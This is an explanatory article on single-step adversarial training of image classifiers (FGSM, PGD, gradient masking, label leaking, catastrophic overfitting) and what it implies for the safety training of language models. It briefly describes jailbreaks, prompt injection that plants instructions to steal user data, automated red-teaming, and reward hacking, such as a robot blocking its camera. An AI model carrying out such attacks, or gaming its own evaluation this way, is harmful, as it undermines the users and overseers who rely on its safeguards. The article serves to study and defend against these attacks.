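# Training against weak attackers: what single-step adversarial training shows about the safety training of language models

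## Attacks, threats and adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. During training, a program attacks the model by searching for such inputs, and the training procedure corrects the model on the ones it finds. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". Developers of language models do something similar when they collect prompts that make a chatbot misbehave and train it to refuse them. In both settings, someone has to choose the attack, and strong attacks usually require far more resources than weak ones.

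Researchers call the harmful inputs adversarial examples. Adversarial images can look harmless. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time, changed its answer.

### The threat model and the attack

A threat model is the set of inputs that an attacker may use and that the model should withstand. An attack is a procedure for finding harmful inputs in that set. A defender wants the model to be safe against the whole set but can only run particular attacks, and many of the field's failures occur because a model withstands those attacks but not other inputs in the set.

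CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 color values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A common threat model lets the attacker change every value by at most 8, written 8/255 because researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. Each value then has up to 17 possible settings, so the attacker can turn a single photograph into roughly $10^{3780}$ different images, of which an attack tests only a handful.

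For a chatbot, the natural threat model is any prompt a user could type. The attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt, and there is no agreed way to measure distance between prompts. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) list this lack of constraints among the main differences from the older image research, along with the difficulty of deciding when an attack has succeeded. People can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, whereas a wrong image label is clearly an error.

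Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a complete threat model also covers the attacker's goals and knowledge. They insist on a threat model because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A threat model also protects the defender from unfair tests. If the defender claims robustness only to pixel changes of up to 8, an attack that changes pixels by 20 does not refute the claim. The pixel limit is artificial, and Carlini and colleagues admit that it matches real threats poorly. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under a realistic one too.

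### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside that average. For a training set of $K$ pictures, the objective becomes:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\max_{\delta_k\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(\theta,\,x_k+\delta_k,\,y_k)$$

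Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_k$ for a picture, $y_k$ for its correct label, $\delta_k$ for the attacker's change to the picture and $L$ for the loss. The subscript $k$ numbers the pictures, and formulas for a single picture omit it. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes the attacker may make, so it encodes the threat model. For each picture, the inner maximization finds the allowed change that raises the current model's loss most, which is exactly the problem of attacking the network. Training then adjusts $\theta$ so that even those changes do little harm.

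If the inner maximum in the formula is small enough for a picture, no attack within the threat model can succeed on that picture, including attacks nobody has invented yet. This guarantee requires the true maximum, which generally can't be computed for networks of useful size. The loss, as a function of $\delta$, has many separate peaks, and reaching the top of one doesn't show whether another is higher. Checking every image is infeasible because there are $10^{3780}$ of them. Schwinn and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard in most practical settings, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

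Random testing does not help much either, because it can miss rare failures, and an attacker who searches deliberately needs to find only one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random trial in a billion. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

So trainers run an attack and use its output in place of the maximum. This makes the error one-sided:

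$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta_{\text{attack}},\, y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

An attack can prove that a model has a weakness, but its failure doesn't prove that the model has none. Mathematical certificates can set an upper bound on the damage, but Schwinn and colleagues report that most certification methods either do not scale to large datasets or add a lot of computation, and that a wide gap remains between the robustness that certificates guarantee and the robustness measured with attacks.

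### FGSM and PGD

The two standard attacks on image classifiers both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each color value, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and how steeply. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is a convenient unit for measuring how much computation an attack needs.

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. It uses one gradient and takes one full-size step:

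$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, essentially every color value moves by the full 8, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. The reasoning behind this single-step attack assumes that the model is close to linear. In a linear model with weights $w$, a change $\eta$ to the input shifts the output by $w^\top\eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the largest shift comes from $\eta=\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$ and equals $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average absolute value of a weight. The shift grows with $n$, so tiny changes to thousands of inputs add up to a large change in the output when they all push it in the harmful direction.

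FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, with $\varepsilon=0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is only roughly linear, so its loss can curve between $x$ and a point a full $\varepsilon$ away. Where it does, the gradient at $x$ poorly predicts the loss at the end of the step.

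Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with the bending by taking small steps and looking again after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The symbol $\Pi$ denotes projection, which under a pixel limit means clipping any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit. The attack usually starts at a random point inside the allowed set, and a patient attacker restarts it several times and keeps the result that is worst for the model.

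A PGD attack with $N$ steps needs $N$ gradient computations, and restarts multiply that number. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, tested their networks with 50 steps and 10 restarts, which takes 500 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM. The gap is narrower in training but still large. Each parameter update also needs a gradient, so a pass through the data with FGSM takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes, while PGD makes training roughly $N$ times slower. In the same paper, with the same speed-up tricks applied to both methods, an FGSM run on CIFAR-10 took about 12 minutes and a seven-step PGD run took about 69.

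To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The searches ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. The team concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will probably not do much better than PGD. The results are decent evidence for this, but the team concedes that they cannot rule out an isolated maximum with a much higher loss.

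This kind of training uses an in-loop attack, which the program recomputes against the current model at every update. Goodfellow and colleagues trained this way in 2014 on an even mix of clean and freshly attacked images. An alternative that takes less compute is a fixed attack set, which the trainers collect beforehand and don't update as the model changes.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, while an attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) splits black-box access further, by whether the attacker sees the model's scores for each possible next word or only the finished text. Researchers who test defenses mostly assume white-box access, even where real attackers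 lack it. This practice comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target computes harmful inputs on another model and tries them on the target. This works because different networks often make mistakes on the same inputs. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against the particular defense. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned the existing attacks against older defenses. Such an attack, run with its default settings against a new defense, may fail for reasons that have little to do with the new defense's safety.

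Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Mądry and colleagues measured it for a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained with seven-step PGD, always with the limit of 8/255:

| Attack | Model on which the attacker computes it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
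| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

The network and the threat model are the same in every row, but accuracy under attack ranges from 86.0% to 45.8%. The lowest figure is the best estimate of the network's robustness, and the true value may be lower still, because an attack can only overestimate robustness. As expected, accuracy is lower when the attack takes more steps, and lower when the attacker can see the network than when they work from a copy.

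### The same ideas for language models

A language model first learns to predict text, including harmful text. Developers then use safety training to teach it to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model based on people's ratings of its answers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the resulting restrictions.

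In a prompt injection, the attacker is typically a third party who plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to steal the user's data or trigger actions the user didn't request. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and uses *direct* prompt injection for a user who overrides the instructions of an application's designer. Nasr and colleagues use "prompt injection" to mean only the third-party kind. A third-party attacker controls only the planted text, whereas a jailbreaker controls the whole prompt.

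Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. People do this by hand and, increasingly, with programs. NIST describes one common type of automated attacker, in which one language model writes prompts, the target answers them, and a judge, usually another model, scores whether each answer is harmful. The score can then be used as a reward to train the attacking model. This method doesn't require access to the target's internals.

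Other automated attackers use gradients, as FGSM and PGD do, but gradients work poorly on text. A gradient describes the effect of infinitesimal changes. A pixel can change by 8/255, but a word can only be replaced whole, so the attacker has to guess at replacements and test them. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a widely used attack from 2023, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to tune a string of 20 tokens, or word pieces. That makes 256,000 queries, whereas Mądry and colleagues' hardest test on a CIFAR-10 image took 20 gradients. The results were still mediocre. Both Schwinn and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that skilled humans regularly beat the automated attacks. On that evidence, the automated attacks of the time were weak, in the sense that they found inputs much less harmful than the worst ones the threat model allows.

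The min-max objective also applies to language models. The set $\mathcal{S}$ becomes the prompts a user could type, and the loss becomes some measure of how harmful the reply is. Developers can again use fixed attacks, by training on a library of known jailbreaks, or in-loop attacks, by running an automated attacker against the model as it learns. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that tested 18 attack methods on 33 language models, also introduced a training method that uses in-loop attacks.

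Work on language models usually reports an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. The name is misleading because the rate is normally the share of *goals* an attacker achieved, such as getting one particular forbidden answer, and studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG on the same model, but they drew 392 replies per goal for their method and only one for GCG. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries succeed at least once with probability $1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98$.

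The judge's errors also distort measured attack success rates. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge more often mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones on the first system and harmful replies for harmless ones on the second. Rates from different threat models are even less comparable, a point that *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, makes about attacks on those systems.

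### A good score against a familiar attack

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits against FGSM. The attack fooled that type of network on 89.4% of test images before this training and 17.9% after it. Adversarial images computed on the original, undefended network fooled the new one slightly more often, 19.6% of the time, although an attacker who can see the new network's gradients should do at least as well as one who cannot. This difference is small and proves little, but the drop to 17.9% has two possible explanations. The network may have become hard to fool, or training may have made the attack worse at finding the inputs that still fool it, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues argued about one-step attacks in general in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). The same question arises whenever a model does well against the attack that its developers trained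 it on.

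## How a model can weaken the attack it is trained on

FGSM computes adversarial images from the gradients of the model under attack, so every training update changes the attack along with the model. Tramèr and colleagues worked out how training could therefore weaken the attack, then tested whether this had happened in large image classifiers.

### Two ways to a low training loss

Training against FGSM puts the output of the one-step attack where the min-max objective has the inner maximum:

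$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\Big(\theta,\;x_k+\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_k,y_k)\big),\;y_k\Big)$$

The parameters $\theta$ now appear in two places, in the loss that training lowers and inside the attack that is supposed to raise it. The loss can't fall below zero, so any $\theta$ that brings it to roughly zero on every attacked picture is a global minimum. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a flexible enough family of models contains at least two very different kinds. One is the robust model that the trainers wanted. No allowed change to the picture produces a high loss, so the FGSM image is about as bad as the worst image, and neither does much harm:

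$$L(\theta^*,\,x_{\text{FGSM}},\,y)\;\approx\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta^*,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;\approx\;0$$

The other kind is a model whose loss bends so sharply near the picture that a straight-line approximation fits it badly. FGSM relies on that approximation, so it lands on a harmless image while harmful ones remain nearby:

$$L(\theta^*,\,x_{\text{FGSM}},\,y)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta^*,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

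This is the degenerate solution. Its training score is the same as the robust model's, so a trainer who looks only at that score can't tell which of the two they have.

The argument applies only to flexible models. Logistic regression has no degenerate solution of this kind, because FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for it. The argument also shows only that degenerate solutions exist, so experiments are needed to find out whether gradient descent reaches one.

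### A one-dimensional example

Take a picture with a single value, which the attacker may change by any amount $d$ between −1 and 1, and suppose that training has produced a model with this loss:

$$L(d)=1+0.5\,d-1.5\,d^3$$

The slope of the loss is $0.5-4.5\,d^2$. At the unchanged picture, $d=0$, the loss is 1 and the slope is 0.5, so FGSM takes its full step to the right, to $d=1$, where the loss is 0. The loss at $d=-1$ is 2.

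The gradient at 0 correctly predicts that the loss rises at first. The loss reaches 1.11 at $d=1/3$, and then the cubic term brings it back down. FGSM fails because it computes the slope only once and extrapolates from it all the way to the edge. A model with a loss of 0 everywhere on the interval would get the same training score.

Other gradient attacks do better on the same curve:

| Attack | Where it ends | Loss |
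|---|---|---|
| One full step from 0 (FGSM) | $d=1$ | 0 |
| Many small steps from 0 | $d=1/3$ | 1.11 |
| Uniform random start, then one step of 2, clipped to the interval | $d=-1$ in two-thirds of draws, otherwise $d=1$ | 2 or 0 |
| Uniform random start, then many small steps | $d=-1$ in one-third of draws, otherwise $d=1/3$ | 2 or 1.11 |

The random start works because the slope is positive only between −1/3 and 1/3. From any point outside that range, a large step along the gradient goes left to the worst point. Small steps from a random start reach the worst point less often, but the loss they reach is always at least 1.11, so this model could not appear robust in training against PGD. Ten restarts of the small-step attack would reach the worst point about 98% of the time.

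Many trainers include clean pictures in the mix, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014, and they would notice that the model has a loss of 1 on the unchanged picture. They would not notice the problem with a slightly different curve. With $L(d)=0.01+0.01d+0.99d^2-1.01d^3$, the loss is 0.01 on the clean picture and 0 on the FGSM picture, but it is still 2 at $d=-1$. This model would look nearly perfect in training on both clean and attacked pictures.

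### How training can get there

The usual update doesn't explicitly optimize for a weaker attack. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent on the parameters can't account for how changing them will change the attack. In practice, the program computes the attacked image, treats it as fixed, and lowers the loss at that image.

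For the true worst case, ignoring the attacker's reaction does no harm. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization. If $\delta^*$ is the change that maximizes the loss, then for continuously differentiable functions

$$\nabla_\theta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;=\;\nabla_\theta\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

when the maximizer is unique, and with several maximizers the right-hand side still gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Mądry and colleagues concede that the theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for their networks, which have kinks, and that PGD only approximates the maximum. They found that the updates lowered the loss under PGD consistently all the same.

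FGSM can end far from the maximum, and then the theorem does not justify training on its attack. In the one-dimensional example, an update lowers the loss at $d=1$. While the slope at 0 stays positive, no update is computed from the loss at $d=-1$, which can stay high or rise. If the slope at 0 turned negative, the next attack would land on $d=-1$ and training would start to lower the loss there. The degenerate solution therefore lasts only while the slope at 0 stays positive. The example is only a sketch of how this could happen, since a real network has thousands of input values and uses the same parameters for every picture.

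In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained a large network on CIFAR-10 against FGSM and compared the average loss that FGSM and PGD images produced at different points in training. After 4,000 updates, the two attacks raised the loss by similar amounts at the perturbation limit of 8/255, but after 60,000 updates PGD raised it far more than FGSM did. The network's outputs on FGSM images and on multi-step images began to diverge after roughly 8,000 updates. When they trained the same type of network against PGD, the two attacks had similar effects throughout training.

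They also plotted the loss against the size of the FGSM step. The loss rose steadily with step size for the PGD-trained network but not for the FGSM-trained network, whose loss behaved like the one-dimensional curve.

### The evidence from ImageNet

The network at the center of the dispute came from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which trained Inception v3, a strong image classifier of the time, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. With pixel changes of up to 16, adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the network's 77.6% on clean images. Under the multi-step version of the same attack, it raised accuracy only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

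Kurakin and colleagues reported the 1.5% openly. They were somewhat reassured by the finding that multi-step attacks transfer poorly between networks. This suggested that an attacker without access to the network would have to use one-step attacks, which the network seemed to withstand.

The network could have collapsed under a multi-step attack even if the one-step attack was still as strong as before. It may have overfit to the training attack, learning to classify one-step images correctly but nothing about other adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues therefore measured the strength of the one-step attack itself.

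They first compared the loss that the one-step attack caused with the loss that a strong multi-step attack caused on the same images. On average, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the multi-step loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained network. For Inception ResNet v2, a second architecture that they trained themselves, the ratio fell from 17% to 8%. Even 19% is a poor approximation, so the attack was already weak before adversarial training. The true ratios may be lower still, because the multi-step attack only gives a lower bound on the maximum loss.

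On Inception v3, training reduced the cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The single gradient therefore contained almost no information about the direction of the multi-step perturbation after training.

Then they tested what other attacks could do to the same networks. These are error rates, so higher numbers are worse for the defender, and the limit for every attack is 16/256:

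| Network | No attack | Its own one-step attack | One-step attack from Inception v4 | One-step attack after a random step | Two-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

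The adversarially trained Inception v3 appears very robust to a one-step attack computed from its own gradients. It misclassifies 26.6% of the images, and it would get most of those wrong without any attack. But when the same kind of attack is computed on Inception v4 and transferred, the error rate is 36.3%. An attacker who can see the model's gradients therefore does worse than one who cannot, whereas on the ordinary networks the attacker who can see the gradients does better.

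The random-step attack is the most damaging result for the defense. Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that if the bending is confined to the neighborhood of the original picture, the attacker should leave that neighborhood before computing the gradient. In the FGSM version, the attacker draws random noise $z$, moves by $\alpha$ along its sign, and spends the rest of the budget on an ordinary gradient step:

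$$x'=x+\alpha\operatorname{sign}(z),\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=x'+(\varepsilon-\alpha)\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

With $\alpha=\varepsilon/2$, half of the permitted change is random and the attack still needs only one gradient. In the one-dimensional example, it would find the worst point in half of all draws. It raised the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. The error of the ordinary Inception v3 rose less, from 69.6% to 80.0%, so a generally better attack does not explain most of the increase on the adversarially trained network.

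On that network, one random step followed by one gradient step even beat two gradient steps, 64.8% to 58.3%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This holds for only one of their two defended ImageNet networks. On the other, the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the two-step attack was still stronger.

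Adding a random step does not guarantee a good training attack either. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small handwritten-digit classifier against the random-step version of FGSM. The classifier reached over 90% accuracy under that attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

### Weaker attacks on other models too

One-step images computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 fooled networks without such training less often than images computed on the ordinary Inception v3 did. The error rate was 30.8% instead of 38.0% on the ordinary Inception ResNet v2, and 31.1% instead of 39.2% on Inception v4. If the network had only learned to resist one-step images, the images computed on it should have fooled the other networks just as often. Tramèr and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that training had degraded the attack itself.

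Another explanation is possible. Defended and undefended networks may simply differ so much that attacks do not carry over from one to the other. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, have data that help here. They trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with and without one-step adversarial training, attacked separately trained copies, and transferred the images. The table shows the accuracy of the targets, so here a low number means a strong attack:

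| Source of the attack | One-step, ordinary target | One-step, defended target | Multi-step, ordinary target | Multi-step, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 16.2% | 66.7% | 2.7% | 55.8% |
| Defended network | 31.6% | 82.7% | 60.1% | 28.5% |

The multi-step columns support the alternative explanation. Multi-step attacks from a defended network work badly on ordinary networks and well on other defended ones, so the two families do have different weaknesses. In the one-step columns, however, images from a defended network are weaker than those from an ordinary network against both families. They leave a defended target's accuracy at 82.7%, while multi-step images from the same source reduce it to 28.5%. Defended networks evidently do share harmful images, but a single gradient step fails to find them. Na and colleagues suggest that training turns the gradient at the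 clean image toward a weaker adversarial point.

The ImageNet results are less clear on this point. One-step adversarial images generated with the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 caused an error rate of 35.9% on the adversarially trained Inception v3, about the same as images generated with ordinary networks.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues classify the effect as gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applies this term to any defense that leaves the attacker without useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction as masking, whether or not the defender intended it.

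The adversarially trained ImageNet network had a larger average gradient than the ordinary network, 0.17 against 0.10. Training had therefore not flattened the loss around each picture, which would have left the attacker no slope to follow. The attacker still gets a strong signal from the gradient, but that signal is misleading.

Many models have gradient masking without any adversarial training. A designer can build it in, for example by adding a preprocessing step that has no derivative or by transforming the input at random. Athalye and colleagues call these designed cases obfuscated gradients and contrast them with networks that learn to make gradient descent fail. They examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two trained models on images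 from multi-step attacks.

Masking offers poor protection because the harmful inputs remain. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), such defenses exploit weaknesses in some attacks, and attackers can often find the adversarial examples again with modest changes to their method. Researchers have since developed many tests for masking, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), which examines a much newer defense, still ranks masking among the most common reasons why a defense looks effective and then fails.

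### Label leaking

A low error under the training attack can have yet another cause. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 against plain FGSM, it classified attacked images *better* than clean ones:

| Training and test attack | Clean images | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 | Limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, computed from the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
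| One step toward the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

An attack that raises accuracy by ten points has clearly failed. Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking. FGSM computes the gradient using the correct label and then changes the picture in a simple, predictable way, so the change contains information about the label. In a two-class linear model with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$ and weights $w$, for example, the FGSM perturbation is $-\varepsilon\,y\operatorname{sign}(w)$, so every picture of one class receives a fixed pattern and every picture of the other class receives its negative. A more flexible network could learn to recognize the pattern and identify the class from it, without using the original picture.

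Formally, a picture's label has leaked if the network classifies the attacked picture correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when the attack did not. Leaking disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label. It also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their output is more varied and harder to recognize.

Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained against FGSM. It leaked at most 79 of 10,000 labels, so leaking explains less than one percentage point of its improvement under that attack. Leaking is a far more serious problem on ImageNet.

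Leaking and a degraded attack are easy to confuse because both make the defender's results look good. In leaking, the network recognizes the attack's signature, but the images may be as harmful as ever to a network that hasn't learned it. When the attack is degraded, its search ends at images that are easy for other networks to classify too. Either effect can make the loss lower on attacked images than on clean ones, as in the one-dimensional example, so a low loss alone doesn't show which has occurred.

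Switching to an attack that never uses the true label removes label leaking, because the attack computes its images from only the original images and the network. The switch doesn't remove the degenerate solution. Inception v3's ratio still fell from 19% to 7% after training against the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the true label.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this again on handwritten digits, computing FGSM from the network's own prediction to prevent leaking. In one architecture, the ratio of one-step to multi-step loss fell from 23% to 1%, and the network's error rate was 4.3% under FGSM and 40.6% when a random step came first. When they added a layer that randomly blanks a fifth of the input during training, the ratio fell only from 25% to 8%, and the random step no longer made the attack stronger. They guess that the blanking diversifies the attacks seen in training,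 which resembles Kurakin and colleagues' explanation of why multi-step attacks don't leak. Both failures seem to depend on the attack being predictable. However, the layer did little for other architectures.

Papers differ in what they mean by "label leaking". Mądry and colleagues use it for a network's overfitting to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, and they don't check whether the label can be recovered from the perturbation. Their FGSM-trained networks did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD at large perturbation limits. This could be because the networks overfitted, because they read the label from the perturbation, or both.

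### The comparison with reward hacking

Tramèr and colleagues relate the degenerate solution to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might learn to block its camera.

The comparison describes the outcome well. The trainers wanted a model with no harmful inputs nearby. They measured this with an attack whose effectiveness depended on the model's own parameters, and the measured loss fell while the harmful inputs remained. The comparison fits this case better than it fits ordinary overfitting, in which the model has no influence on how hard its training examples are.

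The process is less similar. When a reinforcement-learning agent interferes with its own reward, it receives more reward, and the next update makes the interference more likely. A classifier takes no actions, and the usual FGSM update treats the attacked image as fixed, so it doesn't favor parameter changes for making the next attack weaker. A weak attack persists because, once it produces images that don't fool the classifier, the loss is low and training has little left to correct.

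This difference depends on the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried differentiable perturbations, such as adding a scaled gradient instead of its sign, which let training account for how the attack changes as the model changes. In principle this could teach a model to anticipate the attack, but it would also directly reward the model for weakening the attack, which would make the analogy much closer. They found that these perturbations regularized the network far less than FGSM did, perhaps because they are easier to withstand.

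The comparison suggests two possible remedies if the problem is that the model influences its own test. Trainers can use an attack that is harder for the model to weaken, which takes more computation, or one that the model can't influence. Tramèr and colleagues took the second approach with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images computed on other, frozen networks.

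## When a one-step attack is good enough and when training collapses

One-step training does not always end in a degenerate solution. Three years after Tramèr and colleagues described the problem, Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against a version of FGSM and got networks that held up fairly well under PGD. They added a random start. The program first moves every color value by a random amount within the limit, computes the gradient at that point, takes one step of size $\alpha$ and clips the result:

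$$\delta_0\sim\text{Uniform}\,[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n,\qquad \delta=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_0+\alpha\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_0,y)\Big)$$

These are their results for a limit of 8/255:

| Training attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% |
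| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

With a random start and a step of 10/255, one-step training reaches robust accuracy within five points of PGD training, which took more than five times as long. Starting from the previous batch's perturbations works almost as well as a random start. But doubling the step from 8/255 to 16/255 brings robust accuracy back to zero. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, because the two networks with no robustness classify clean images about as well as the others.

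The 46% could be a product of gradient masking. Wong and colleagues checked for masking on handwritten digits, using networks small enough for a program to compute the exact worst case. At a limit of 0.1, verified accuracy was 96.8% after random-start FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training, so the robustness from one-step training was real, at least for those small networks. The exact computation was too slow at 0.3, the limit they had trained for, and it is infeasible for CIFAR-10 networks.

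### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues noticed that the networks in the failed runs first became moderately robust, then lost all of that robustness within one or two epochs (passes through the training data). They named this catastrophic overfitting.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) compared the one-step attack FGSM with the multi-step attack PGD on ResNet-18, a common image classifier, which they trained against plain FGSM at 8/255. Early in training, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A trainer who tracked only accuracy under FGSM would have thought the model had become much more robust.

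They also tracked how straight the loss was around each picture, with a quantity called gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta\sim\text{Uniform}[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Gradient alignment compares the gradient at a picture with the gradient at a random point nearby. The value is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the allowed set, in which case FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. It is about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and so did the similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations.

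An untrained ResNet-18 already has a gradient alignment of 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a very wide network with one convolutional layer has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5 at random initialization. FGSM is therefore a decent attack on such networks at first, which explains why the early epochs go well.

A tiny network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters, collapsed in the same way at a limit of 10/255. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel noise. A faint random change to the picture switched on nearly half of this filter's outputs, which completely changed the gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks, so larger models may not collapse this way.

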